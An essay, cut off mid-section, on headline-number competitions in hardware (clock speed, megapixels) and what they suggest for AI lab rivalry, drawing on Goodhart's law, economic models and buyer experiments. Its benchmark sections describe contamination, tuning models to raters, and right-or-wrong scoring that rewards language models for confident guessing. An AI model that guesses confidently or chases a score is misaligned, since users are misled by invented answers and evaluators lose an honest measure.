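# Headline-number competitions in hardware and what they predict for AI lab rivalry

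## What a headline-number competition is

A headline-number competition is a rivalry in which firms try to beat each other on one advertised figure, such as a processor's gigahertz, a camera's megapixels or a vacuum cleaner's watts. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, counted artificial intelligence among these rivalries when he spoke at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 13 April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model*, 2023).

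Altman said that the parameter count got "way too much focus". Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside an AI model that training sets, and their total had become the usual way to compare language models. Landymore's *CEO of OpenAI Says Making Models Bigger Is Already Played Out* gives about 1.5 billion parameters for GPT-2, from 2019, and 175 billion for GPT-3, from the following year. The focus on parameters reminded Altman of the 1990s and 2000s, when chip makers competed on gigahertz because everyone wanted a big number to point to.

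He predicted from this comparison that the era of giant models was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways. The Decoder's *Large language models* reports his hardware example, that the clock speed of a phone's chip hardly matters today, though the chip is far more powerful than earlier processors. On this view, labs should compete on what a model can do, and might improve that with fewer parameters or with several smaller models working together. He acknowledged that parameter counts might keep rising.

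Altman had a reason to call parameter counts unimportant, whether or not they are, because OpenAI had just stopped publishing them. GPT-4 was the first model whose count it withheld, as The Decoder notes. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, adds that GPT-4's training reportedly cost $100 million and that cost probably lay behind his thinking. Altman did not turn against size for good. In The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, he tells a Stanford audience that the data clearly supports continued scaling, which means building models with more data, more computing and usually more parameters. The two remarks are consistent if the first was about what to advertise, but less so if it was a forecast of how labs would build models.

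The comparison is still worth testing. The gigahertz race ended, and if parameter counts are the same sort of number, we should expect them to lose their influence on buyers too, perhaps along with the other figures that AI firms now announce.

### Races and ordinary competition

A headline number is the figure that sellers advertise most prominently and that buyers use to compare products. It is nearly always a proxy for something harder to measure. For example, computer makers have advertised clock speed in gigahertz, but most buyers want a computer that doesn't keep them waiting.

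John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, use cases from economics, neuroscience and ecology to explain why people rely on proxies for what they value. They argue that anyone pursuing a goal in a complex setting faces three limits, all of which apply to a shopper. She cannot observe most of what she cares about before she buys, she cannot foresee everything she will do with the product over the years she owns it, and to choose one product she has to rank them all on a single scale, even if she never writes it down. An advertised figure provides that scale without any effort on her part. *Against proxy* concedes that a proxy by definition leaves out part of what people value, but adds that it can still be a sensible basis for a decision when the full value is too complicated to measure.

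So buying by the number can be reasonable, and a market is not a headline-number competition ("race" for short) just because buyers look at numbers. In a race, a firm gains by raising the number and earns little from improvements that don't affect it. In ordinary competition on quality, a firm gains from any improvement that buyers notice through use, reviews or reputation.

John and colleagues distinguish work that improves the product without changing the number, work that improves both, and work that raises only the number. A buyer who rewards the number hopes for work that improves both, but she also gives sellers a reason to do work that raises only the number, possibly at the expense of work that would have improved the product without changing the number. That incentive grows with how much the seller stands to gain from a higher number and how many ways there are to raise it without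 helping the buyer. If the only way to raise the number also improved the product, a race would be indistinguishable from ordinary competition, and nobody would have reason to complain.

Most markets have some of each, since people who compare megapixels also look at price and brand. A rough test for headline-number competition is whether a firm could win sales with a change that raised the number but made the product no better.

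### The numbers and what buyers wanted from them

Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor runs per second, measured in megahertz (millions) or gigahertz (billions). Buyers wanted programs to run fast, but that also depends on instructions per clock, the average number of instructions a processor completes in one cycle, which varies between processors. Multiplying the two gives the number of instructions a chip completes per second. A 3-gigahertz chip that completes one instruction per cycle completes 3 billion per second, while a 2-gigahertz chip that completes two per cycle completes 4 billion, despite its lower advertised clock speed.

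Megapixels count the dots in a digital photograph, in millions. Buyers wanted good pictures, which also depend on the lens, the light and the sensor. Horsepower measures how fast an engine can do work, and car buyers wanted quick acceleration. An amplifier's watts measure the power it can send to loudspeakers, and buyers wanted sound that stayed clean when loud. A vacuum cleaner's watts usually measure the electricity it uses rather than how well it cleans a carpet, which is what buyers cared about.

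Computer makers also advertised scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare products. Buyers wanted to know how quickly a machine would do their own work. A benchmark comes closer to measuring that than clock speed does because it times the machine on tasks, but someone other than the buyer chose those tasks.

AI firms have offered three such figures, including parameter count and context window. Parameter count stood for a model's capability. The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model accepts at once, as advertised by its maker. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. Buyers wanted a model that could make use of a long contract or a large body of code, but a model can accept a document and still fail to use what is in it. Effective context length, the input length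 up to which a model still performs a stated task at a stated accuracy, is closer to what they wanted.

The third figure is the position or score on a leaderboard, a public ranking of products by benchmark score or by users' votes. Buyers wanted to know which model would serve them best. A good benchmark score may reflect memorization if the model's training data included the benchmark's questions or answers, a problem called contamination. A model's score can also vary with the harness, which is the software, prompts and tools used with the model during a test.

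### Goodhart's law

The usual explanation of what goes wrong in such races is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people aim at it. The law began as a remark about money. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England for many years, had written a paper in 1970 with a colleague named Crockett on whether the amount of money in the economy predicted output and prices. The early results pointed to a fairly stable link, according to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018). Central banks were then starting to set targets for money to control inflation, and each chose the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income.

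By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a short entry reposted by a central-banking blog, Goodhart recalls that the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had picked as targets, though he grants that the oil shock and the property boom and bust would have disturbed the figures anyway. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure "for control purposes". The speech was titled "Problems of Monetary Management", according to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. He says he meant the remark half as a joke and based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

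The best-known wording came 22 years later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was writing about the spread of audit in British universities, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997). Hood and Piotrowska's *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* notes that she was following an earlier writer, Keith Hoskin. Her sentence is catchier than Goodhart's and makes a stronger claim. Goodhart described a tendency, whereas "ceases" rules out a measure that gets somewhat worse but remains useful.

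A correlation can break down without anyone cheating. In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) imagines that wedding ring sales predict births a year or so later, and a government therefore restricts ring sales to slow population growth. Couples marry without rings and have children anyway, so the correlation, though real, disappears once the government tries to use it to control births.

Hood and Piotrowska use "gaming" for tactics that defeat the purpose of a rule without plainly breaking it. Their classic example, perhaps apocryphal, is a cartoon of a Soviet factory that meets a target for nails, set in tons, by making one gigantic nail. In their study of British public spending, officials gamed the rules mainly by putting items under whichever heading made the totals look better. Sellers can do something similar with an advertised figure when no rule fixes how to measure it, because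 they can choose the test conditions. AI benchmarks offer more ways to do this. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists training on public data that includes the test items, selective reporting, and tuning a model to the tastes of the people who rate it.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which people can push a metric until pushing it further is useless or harmful. Later mathematical work examines when that point arrives. Let M be the advertised number, G the quality the buyer wants, and ξ the gap between them, so that M = G + ξ. Suppose buyers take only products whose number falls in the top share α, so that a smaller α means heavier pressure on the number. In *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the outcome depends on the tails of the two distributions, that is, on how likely extreme values of G and ξ are.

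If extreme quality is more common than extreme gaps between number and quality, a very high number usually marks a very good product, so choosing by the number still works. The paper's term for this is benign Goodhart. As extreme gaps become more common, the correlation between number and quality among the chosen products falls towards zero, and a still higher number gains the buyer nothing (weak Goodhart). Past that point the correlation turns negative, and buyers who insist on higher numbers get worse products (strong Goodhart).

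*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the simplifying assumption that the gap is independent of the quality. It finds that the dependence does not change the nature of the effect when extreme values of both are rare. Both papers concern the training of AI models, where an algorithm does the searching, so they apply to shops and factories only by analogy. They treat the gap as a random variable, whereas a seller may widen it on purpose. They are still a useful corrective to Strathern's sentence, because they leave open, for each number, whether aiming at it did any harm.

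John and colleagues reach a similar view from their cases. They prefer the term "proxy failure" and use it for a divergence that is often only partial. Some numbers inflate for every product and still rank the products correctly. John and colleagues also note that a company whose internal targets drift too far from what customers want will lose money and may go bankrupt. That protection looks weaker in a headline-number race, because customers themselves choose by the proxy and a company can gain sales from the drift for a time. The correction comes only when buyers learn, from use or from someone they trust, that the higher number did them no good.

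### Four questions for any race

A headline number may have tracked what buyers wanted early on and stopped later, or tracked it among products of one design but not across designs. Clock speed, for example, is a poor way to compare chips that differ in instructions per clock. To raise the number, firms may have spent more money, accepted more heat or noise, or used engineering time that would have gone into something buyers would have liked more. The race may have ended because of physics, a regulator, a better-informed public or a change of strategy by the leading firm. The advertisements would change in the same way in each case, with the number no longer coming first.

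It also matters whether anything replaced the number, because a successor can start the same trouble again. In the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), Oliver Braganza, one of John's co-authors, says that combining several measures is almost always useful. He adds that people tend to keep adding measures as each new distortion comes to light, a process known as the "proxy treadmill", and that measuring takes time and money.

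No single kind of evidence answers all four questions. An economic model can show what rival firms would do if buyers saw only one number, including what they would be tempted to give up, but not whether any firm did it. Experiments with buyers can establish that a bigger figure changes what people choose, even when it makes no difference to the product, but they provide no evidence about engineering. A case history can follow a race from start to finish, including the trade-offs inside the product, but it covers only one race, and several possible causes of that race's end may have occurred in the same year.

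Comparing a market before and after a new rule gives the most direct evidence of what stops a race. But other changes can coincide with the rule, a weakness Goodhart admitted in his own evidence, where the oil shock and the monetary targets came together. An audit, in which someone other than the seller repeats or inspects the measurement, can settle whether the figure is honest, but an honest figure may still be a poor guide to what the buyer wanted.

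## What economic models predict when buyers see one number

A firm that competes on one number has a reason to neglect whatever the number leaves out. The best-known model of this problem, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), concerns employees rather than products. An employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. A bonus for a measured task makes the worker put more effort into it. If all her tasks draw on the same limited attention, she also puts less effort into the others.

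Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking and more on the narrow skills the tests covered. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her pupils answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her own rating. Contamination can raise an AI model's benchmark score in a similar way.

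The best size for the bonus depends on how the tasks interact. If drilling the basics also makes it easier to teach reasoning, the bonus for test scores should be larger. If the two compete for the same hours, it should be smaller, and sometimes zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove an extreme case in which a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not how much care he takes. If the job is worthless without care, a flat fee is better than any bonus for finishing on time. The proof assumes that the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the homeowner asks.

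A shopper who buys by the headline number rewards sellers for raising it, as a bonus would. She can't replace that reward with a flat fee, because she has to choose one product over another. But she can learn more about the products' other qualities or give the number less weight.

An example shows how much that weight matters. Suppose a firm has 10 units of effort to split between the headline number, h, and quality that buyers can't see, q. The product is worth √h + √q to the buyer, so each extra unit of effort on either one adds less than the unit before. An even split gives the highest possible value, √5 + √5, or 4.47. If buyers respond only to h, the firm puts all 10 units there and the value falls to √10, or 3.16. If buyers give q half the weight it deserves, the firm maximizes √h + ½√q by putting 8 units into h and 2 into q, and the product is worth 4.24.

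So buyers who half-notice quality lose only about 5% of the best possible value, against 29% for buyers who ignore it. The 5% loss is this small partly because the square roots make the first units of effort on q very productive. Buyers could lose everything if the product were worthless without q, as in the contractor's case. With a value of √(h × q), an even split gives 5, while putting all the effort into the number gives 0. The example also assumes that h and q compete for effort, which is not always true.

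### Why rivals follow each other

A firm with no rival might keep working on q if it cared about its customers or its reputation, but competition makes this harder. Suppose two firms sell to 100 buyers. Forty buy whichever product has the higher number, and the other 60 divide evenly between the firms because of price, brand or habit. Each firm can keep splitting its effort evenly or put all of it into the number. The table gives firm A's sales, then firm B's.

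| | B keeps an even split | B puts everything into the number |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps an even split** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **A puts everything into the number** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

Whatever B does, A sells 20 more by putting everything into the number, and the same is true for B. Both do it and end up with the 50 sales they started with, but every buyer now has a product worth 3.16 instead of 4.47.

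The firms can lose too. If raising the number costs each firm the equivalent of 10 sales, both end up with 40 instead of the 50 they would have had if neither had raised it. Neither can safely hold back, because a firm that does so alone gets 30. Raising the number stops being profitable when the next step costs more than the sales it would win. This can happen because steps become more expensive or because fewer buyers choose by the number. If only 10 of the 100 buyers did, a higher number would win five sales at a cost of 10, so neither firm would raise it.

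Firms competing on one number could waste effort even if that number ranks their products correctly. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) cites George Akerlof's "rat race", in which employees work faster than is good for society to distinguish themselves from less talented coworkers. Their pace does reveal their talent, but the extra work is wasteful.

### Buyers who know better

In these examples buyers neglect quality because they can't see it. *Competition for Attention* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2016) models buyers who know everything relevant but still judge badly, because their attention goes to whatever stands out. Two firms each choose a quality and then a price. Buyers pay more attention to whichever attribute, quality or price, differs more between the products in percentage terms, and discount the other by a factor δ between 0 and 1.

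If one product has a quality worth $60 to buyers and costs $30, and another has a quality worth $40 and costs $15, the first is the better deal, with a surplus of $30 against $25. But its price is double the other's and its quality is only 50% higher, so price stands out. With δ at one half, buyers give quality half its weight. They value the first product at 30 − 30 = $0 and the second at 20 − 15 = $5, so they choose the second. If both prices rise by $20, the gap is still $15, but $50 is only 43% more than $35, so quality stands out and buyers switch to the first product.

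In the model, two firms with the same costs end up selling identical products, often with too much quality or too little. Neither firm can easily change this. When quality is too high, a firm that lowered it and cut its price to match would draw buyers' attention to the lost quality rather than the saving. Bordalo and colleagues do not discuss headline numbers, and their buyers know the true quality, so the model applies to headline-number races only by analogy. Still, a processor maker that offered fewer gigahertz for less money might well have faced the same difficulty.

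Bordalo and colleagues also describe how a market can shift from competing on price to competing on quality. Until the late 1980s the big American coffee roasters competed on price, used more of the cheaper robusta beans, and failed when they tried to sell something better. Starbucks then offered a much larger improvement. Specialty coffee grew from under 10% of sales in 1989 to 40% in 1997, while total coffee drinking hardly changed. They argue that the improvement had to be large enough to shift attention from price to quality across the whole market. They grant that more complicated changes in supply and demand might also explain this history, so the case illustrates the model more than it tests it.

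### What buyers make of silence

A firm that is losing a race, or is tired of one, could stop publishing its number, but in theory buyers would then assume the worst. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains why, using the example of a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may stay silent, but he may not lie. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", she concludes that there are exactly six. The seller therefore gains nothing from vagueness and states the true number, even if he has no competitors.

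Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman who knows several facts about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism," assuming that anything he conceals is bad, so his best strategy is to reveal everything.

The argument predicts that when a firm stops publishing its headline number, buyers will assume the number is the worst one consistent with what they know, even if the firm gives a respectable reason, such as that the number has become meaningless. A firm that is ahead should therefore keep publishing, and so should one in the middle, to avoid being mistaken for the one at the bottom.

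The prediction holds only if claims can be verified at negligible cost, as Hotz and Xiao emphasize in their summary of the two papers. Buyers must also notice that the figure is missing, know that the seller has it, and agree on whether a higher or lower number is better. AI parameter counts, which OpenAI stopped publishing with GPT-4, meet these conditions poorly. Customers who reach a model only through its maker's service can't count its parameters, and a lab may withhold the count to avoid helping its rivals. If the lab loses no customers, buyers may not have cared about the number, or they may have accepted secrecy as normal.

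Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favorable ones, so if she can take in only one, he picks the figure that makes his product look best. This comes close to describing a headline number, but it doesn't explain a race, because sellers with different strengths would each advertise a different figure. For a race to start, something has to make buyers ask every seller for the same number, such as a convention in the trade or a ranking in the press.

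### Tests that reward guessing

AI benchmarks supply numbers of that kind, and many have a flaw that the multitask model would predict. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A language model with a 1% chance of being right therefore gains 0.01 points on average by answering and nothing by admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason language models keep inventing plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. Kalai asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

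Of the ten popular benchmarks that they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding special tests for hallucination will help much, since the older tests would outweigh them. They propose changing the scoring of the established benchmarks instead. Each question would state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then expects

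p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.5 a mistake costs one point, at 0.75 it costs three (the paper prints two, a slip), and at 0.9 it costs nine.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One leaves the remaining 40 blank, and the other guesses and gets 10 of them right. Under the usual scoring, the guesser wins 70 to 60. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it loses 40 to 60, and with a three-point penalty it scores −20. In the multitask model's terms, the penalty makes the score measure the neglected task, which is knowing when not to answer.

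Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, so an explanation that blamed other people's tests was convenient for them. The arithmetic is still sound, but it doesn't apply equally to every test. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announced a factual test from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that evaluates AI models, also criticizes unpenalized guessing but accepts that failed attempts can be useful elsewhere, for example in writing new software.

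AA-Omniscience subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Artificial Analysis also reports how often a model guesses. This "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model did not get right that it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and the Google models at high effort. The effort setting matters, since Artificial Analysis' page of current results, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort.

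If right-or-wrong scoring left labs no choice, all four models would guess nearly all the time. The incentive is real, but it clearly doesn't settle the outcome. Nor is the difference a fixed trait of each company. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had guessed at a rate of 88%, against 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. Its successor cut the rate by 38 points, as The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the newer model gave up no accuracy to achieve this. (The firm changed its questions in October, so the later 59% needn't mean a relapse.)

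One possible reason is that a ranking people watch now penalizes wrong guesses. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm's overall index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to not guessing wrongly. Another 10% goes to HLE-Diamond, a set of hard questions with no penalty for mistakes. If the two imaginary models performed the same way on both tests, the cautious one would get 11 of the 15 points for AA-Omniscience and six of the 10 for HLE-Diamond, while the guesser would get seven on each, for totals of 17 and 14. That fits the fall in guessing, though it doesn't prove that the index caused it. A model might also have learned to hold back only on tests that penalize mistakes and keep guessing elsewhere.

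The guessing rate would make a poor headline number on its own. The third-lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis page, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. Those figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong, more than half of those it failed to get right, so the most knowledgeable model on the list often guesses when it doesn't know. Labs have begun to advertise such rates anyway. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% later the same day. Both are far below the 51% that Artificial Analysis measured for the same model, so OpenAI was evidently counting something different.

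### How much weight buyers give the number

When buyers watch one number, economic theory can predict which way firms will shift their effort, but not how much. In the example with 10 units of effort, the size of the shift depends on w, the weight buyers give to unseen quality relative to the weight it deserves. The firm sets q at w² times h. If w is 0.1, the product is worth 3.46, about 23% below the best possible. The loss is 14% if w is 0.25 and 5% if w is 0.5. The harm from a race therefore depends heavily on w, and finding a realistic value takes experiments with buyers.

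Buyers probably also differ in how much weight they give to unseen quality. A company that tests 20 computers before ordering a thousand will give it more weight than someone who buys one computer from an advertisement.

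## What experiments show about buyers and specifications

*Specification Seeking* (Hsee, Yang and colleagues, 2009) tested whether people who can judge a product for themselves still rely on its specifications. In all five of its studies, participants chose between two versions of one product and favored the one with the higher specifications. The products were digital cameras, towels, sesame oil, cell phones and potato chips, according to a University of Chicago press release, *We've got your number* (2008).

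The participants in the camera study were students at a Chinese university, according to PCR's *Study*. The researchers used Photoshop to make a sharper version and a more vivid version of one photograph, then told the students that the two came from different cameras. Time's *Swaying Shoppers* adds that the students heard they would never print a photo larger than the sample, so extra resolution would not help them. Of the students who saw only the photos, 26% chose the camera with the sharper picture. A second group also learned that this camera had 4 megapixels and the other had 2, and 75% chose it. A third group learned the resolution as the number of dots along the diagonal, 2,900 for the sharper camera, and 51% chose it.

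With no figures, 74 in 100 students preferred the vivid picture. Showing them megapixels won over about two-thirds of those students, and showing them the number of dots along the diagonal won over about one-third. In the earlier example of two rival firms, 40 of 100 buyers followed the number, which looks cautious compared with the megapixel result. These shares don't give a value for w, the weight buyers put on unseen quality, because nobody measured how much better the students thought one picture was than the other.

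The diagonal figure probably influenced choices less because it makes the cameras look more alike. Doubling the pixel count lengthens the diagonal by only 41%, so a 2-megapixel sensor would have about 2,050 dots along its diagonal, compared with 2,900 for a 4-megapixel sensor of the same shape. A seller can choose which figure to print for the same sensor.

A student might still have had a good reason to follow the megapixels, which are real information about a camera. The student might have wanted to crop photos, or assumed that the maker of a better sensor also builds better cameras. The sesame oil study answers part of this objection. CBS News' *Study* describes a scale for the oil's aroma that the researchers had made up. They warned participants that the scale meant nothing, but it swayed their choices anyway.

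In the towel study, participants produced the specification themselves. One towel was softer and the other looked better, and 57% of a comparison group chose the softer one. Another group first drew a circle for each towel, larger for a softer towel, and estimated each circle's area. In that group, 83% chose the softer towel, though the areas gave them no information they hadn't already got by touch. Time quotes Hsee's explanation of the camera result, that people don't trust their own experience but do trust numbers. The towel result may instead have occurred because drawing circles for softness made people think about softness and forget about looks. An advertisement that gives one figure might work in the same way.

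In Studies 4 and 5, apparently the ones on phones and potato chips, specifications affected how much people liked a product less than they affected which one people chose. CBS News also describes an experiment that isn't among the five studies and may come from earlier work. Participants could do a short proofreading task for 60 points or a longer one for 100. Sixty points bought a serving of vanilla ice cream, and 100 bought the same amount of pistachio. Most took the longer task, yet most said later that they would enjoy the vanilla more.

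So a higher number can win the sale without making the buyer any happier with the product.

### The same gap in bigger numbers

The switch from megapixels to the diagonal changed the ratio between the two cameras as well as the size of the figures. Pandelaere, Briers and Lembregts (2011), in *How to Make a 29% Increase Look Bigger*, changed only the unit. They found that a difference looks larger in the unit that gives bigger numbers, and that people then switch to the higher-quality option. For example, a nine-year warranty is 29% longer than a seven-year one in either unit, but the gap is 2 in years and 24 in months. More people chose a healthy snack when the energy content of the snacks was given in kilojoules rather than kilocalories. One kilocalorie is about 4.2 kilojoules, so a gap of 100 becomes about 420.

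Their explanation of this "unit effect" is that people attend to the number and neglect the unit. Pandelaere and colleagues also report that reminding people that other units exist was enough to make the effect disappear. *The role of evaluation mode on the unit effect* (Schley, Lembregts and Peters, 2017) found the effect in three studies when people judged the options side by side, and a weaker version when they judged them one after another. A comparison table should therefore produce a stronger effect than a series of trials.

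Sellers don't always pick the unit with the biggest number. Chip makers moved from megahertz to gigahertz, although 3,000 MHz looks like more than 3 GHz. *Fooled by Numbers* (Lembregts, 2015) suggests a possible reason. It found that people often have a favorite unit for an attribute, usually one that keeps numbers small but precise enough, and that they find a product more attractive when it is described in that unit. This effect appeared when people judged one product alone but not when they compared several. Familiar units may still affect comparisons, since *Kilo what?* (2020) found that they made people more sensitive to differences in energy efficiency between products.

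Buyers also judge a difference against the range of figures on the market. Pandelaere explains in The Jury Expert that the gap between a four-year and a five-year warranty looks larger to people who hear that most warranties run from three to six years than to people who hear that they run from one to nine. By the same reasoning, a small lead could look large on a leaderboard where every model scores within a few points of the others.

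### How far to trust the experiments

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the five specification-seeking studies. A related finding, the attraction effect, has not replicated well. This effect is the tendency to favor an option more when a similar but worse option is also on offer. *The Limits of Attraction* reports a series of studies with between 68 and 681 participants each, including people from three universities and picnickers at a Fourth of July celebration. Participants judged products by experience instead of reading figures about them, and none of the studies showed the effect. A famous effect on choice can therefore disappear when the setup changes. The result also fits the specification studies rather well, since the bias did not appear when people had no numbers to read.

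Students choosing between two doctored photographs are also a narrow sample of buyers, and they spent no money of their own. Knowledge of the product probably makes a difference. Nam, Wang and Lee (2012), in *Product selection*, studied choices of phones, cameras, MP3 players and laptops, and found that less knowledgeable consumers tend to decide on differences that are easy to compare. The Rotterdam School of Management describes a similar limit for a related trick: giving a product's sugar content in cubes instead of grams has less effect on people who know the field well. If knowledge does weaken these effects, a headline number should work best on new buyers, and a race would start most easily in a market full of them.

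### How companies choose AI models

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a survey of 100 chief information officers as evidence that companies now routinely consider outside benchmark scores when selecting models. He is arguing that buyers rely too heavily on faulty coding scores and that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail. The survey is probably *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), who work for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and wrote it to help startup founders understand corporate customers. The firm is also an investor in OpenAI, as The Decoder notes in its report on a later survey in the series.

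Wang and colleagues surveyed officers in 15 industries and spoke with more than two dozen buyers. They found that companies increasingly consult outside rankings such as LM Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. But companies use these rankings as a first filter, then run their own tests and ask their staff. One buyer said it was "hard to pick without really trialing things."

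That role is weaker than the one megapixels had in the camera study, but it is still important, because a model that misses the shortlist never gets a trial, however good it is. A lab therefore has a strong reason to score well enough to make the shortlist, and less reason to raise its score further.

These buyers also considered factors other than the score. Security and cost had become more important, and one executive said price mattered much more now that all the models performed well enough for most tasks. Many officers bought the company version of ChatGPT because their employees already loved it and knew the name. Some 37% of respondents were using five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier, mainly because different models suited different tasks.

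The 2026 survey, a16z's *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, found that 75% of Anthropic's customers had a recent model, Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, in production, while only 46% of OpenAI's customers had GPT-5.2 or its Pro version. Many companies had stayed with older OpenAI models instead of following the top score, often because they had adopted those models early and they still worked well enough. The respondents were executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, and a16z left out AI coding startups, which may behave quite differently.

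Researchers with less at stake found a similar pattern. *More than Marketing?* (2024) draws on interviews with people who use AI benchmarks. Its label for comparing two models in a standardized way has a count of 18, while its label for deciding whether to use a model for a particular job has a count of three. Another label, with a count of four, covers people who wanted no information from a benchmark and ran it because a customer had asked.

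For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), who declared no ties to any leaderboard, interviewed eight computer science researchers, six of them students. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the interviews. Those who knew them distrusted the rankings but still used them as rough guides. Seven chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues, and seven wanted leaderboards to show cost. Eight people recruited through one university and its contacts can't represent all researchers, let alone all buyers. Leaderboards may also have influenced these choices indirectly, if the colleagues who recommended a model first heard of it from a ranking.

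### Leaderboard rank and use

No good study yet shows whether a higher place on a leaderboard wins a model more users. The closest, *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026), compares LM Arena ratings with usage on OpenRouter, a company that sells access to hundreds of models through one interface. Over time the top of the rankings became more crowded, and use spread across more developers. That could happen if buyers follow rank, because a crowded top leaves no clear leader, or if they ignore rank and choose by price or task.

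Raman and colleagues also modeled rivals who divide their effort among several abilities to win more head-to-head comparisons. Firms that turn effort into ability in similar ways can end up with similar models, while firms with different strengths can keep those strengths. In the LM Arena data, developers improved most in the categories where they lagged but kept some of their advantages. A score that combines many tasks gives firms different ways to win, unlike the single number in the two-firm example.

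Other usage data have similar gaps. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) uses OpenRouter records from a period when traffic grew from about 50 billion to more than 250 billion tokens a day. Customers adopted new models within weeks, and applications often used several at once. But a new model's score, price, news coverage and new abilities all arrive on the same day, so its early popularity can't show which of them attracted people. OpenRouter's customers also chose a service built for easy switching, so they probably switch more than most. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts downloads of publicly available models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, but these counts don't show why people chose a model.

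A better test would look for changes in rank that have nothing to do with the model. When a leaderboard replaces its questions or scoring rule, some models suddenly move up or down even though they haven't changed. If their use then changed too, the change in rank would be the likely cause.

### Choosing once and choosing again

A camera buyer chooses once and lives with the result, whereas an AI customer can try several models cheaply and switch the next month. How much customers like a product should therefore matter more with AI, and specifications barely affected liking in the experiments. Customers also tend to try models one after another, and Schley and colleagues found a weaker unit effect under that condition.

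Trials can also mislead. *Product experience is seductive* argues that people believe they have learned more from using a product than they have. A week with a chatbot shows its tone and speed quite well, but the user may never ask one of the rare questions to which it invents an answer. A good benchmark could be a better guide to those errors.

Switching is also becoming harder. Wang and colleagues found that companies hesitate to change models once they have built agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. One executive said that his company had tuned all its prompts for OpenAI's models, and that switching could take a lot of engineering time. A company in that position is more like the camera buyer, and the score that got a model onto its shortlist may still affect which model it uses long after better ones appear.

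## The record of processor clock speed

People buying a computer around 2000 often had only a figure to go on, unlike the students in the camera study, who also had two photographs. Buyers could not see how fast a processor was by looking at the box, so they relied on its clock speed. This started a race, and there is good evidence about the engineering because designers at Intel and IBM published detailed calculations of how fast a chip's clock should run.

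Clock speed is one of three things that determine how long a task takes:

time = instructions ÷ (instructions per clock × clock speed)

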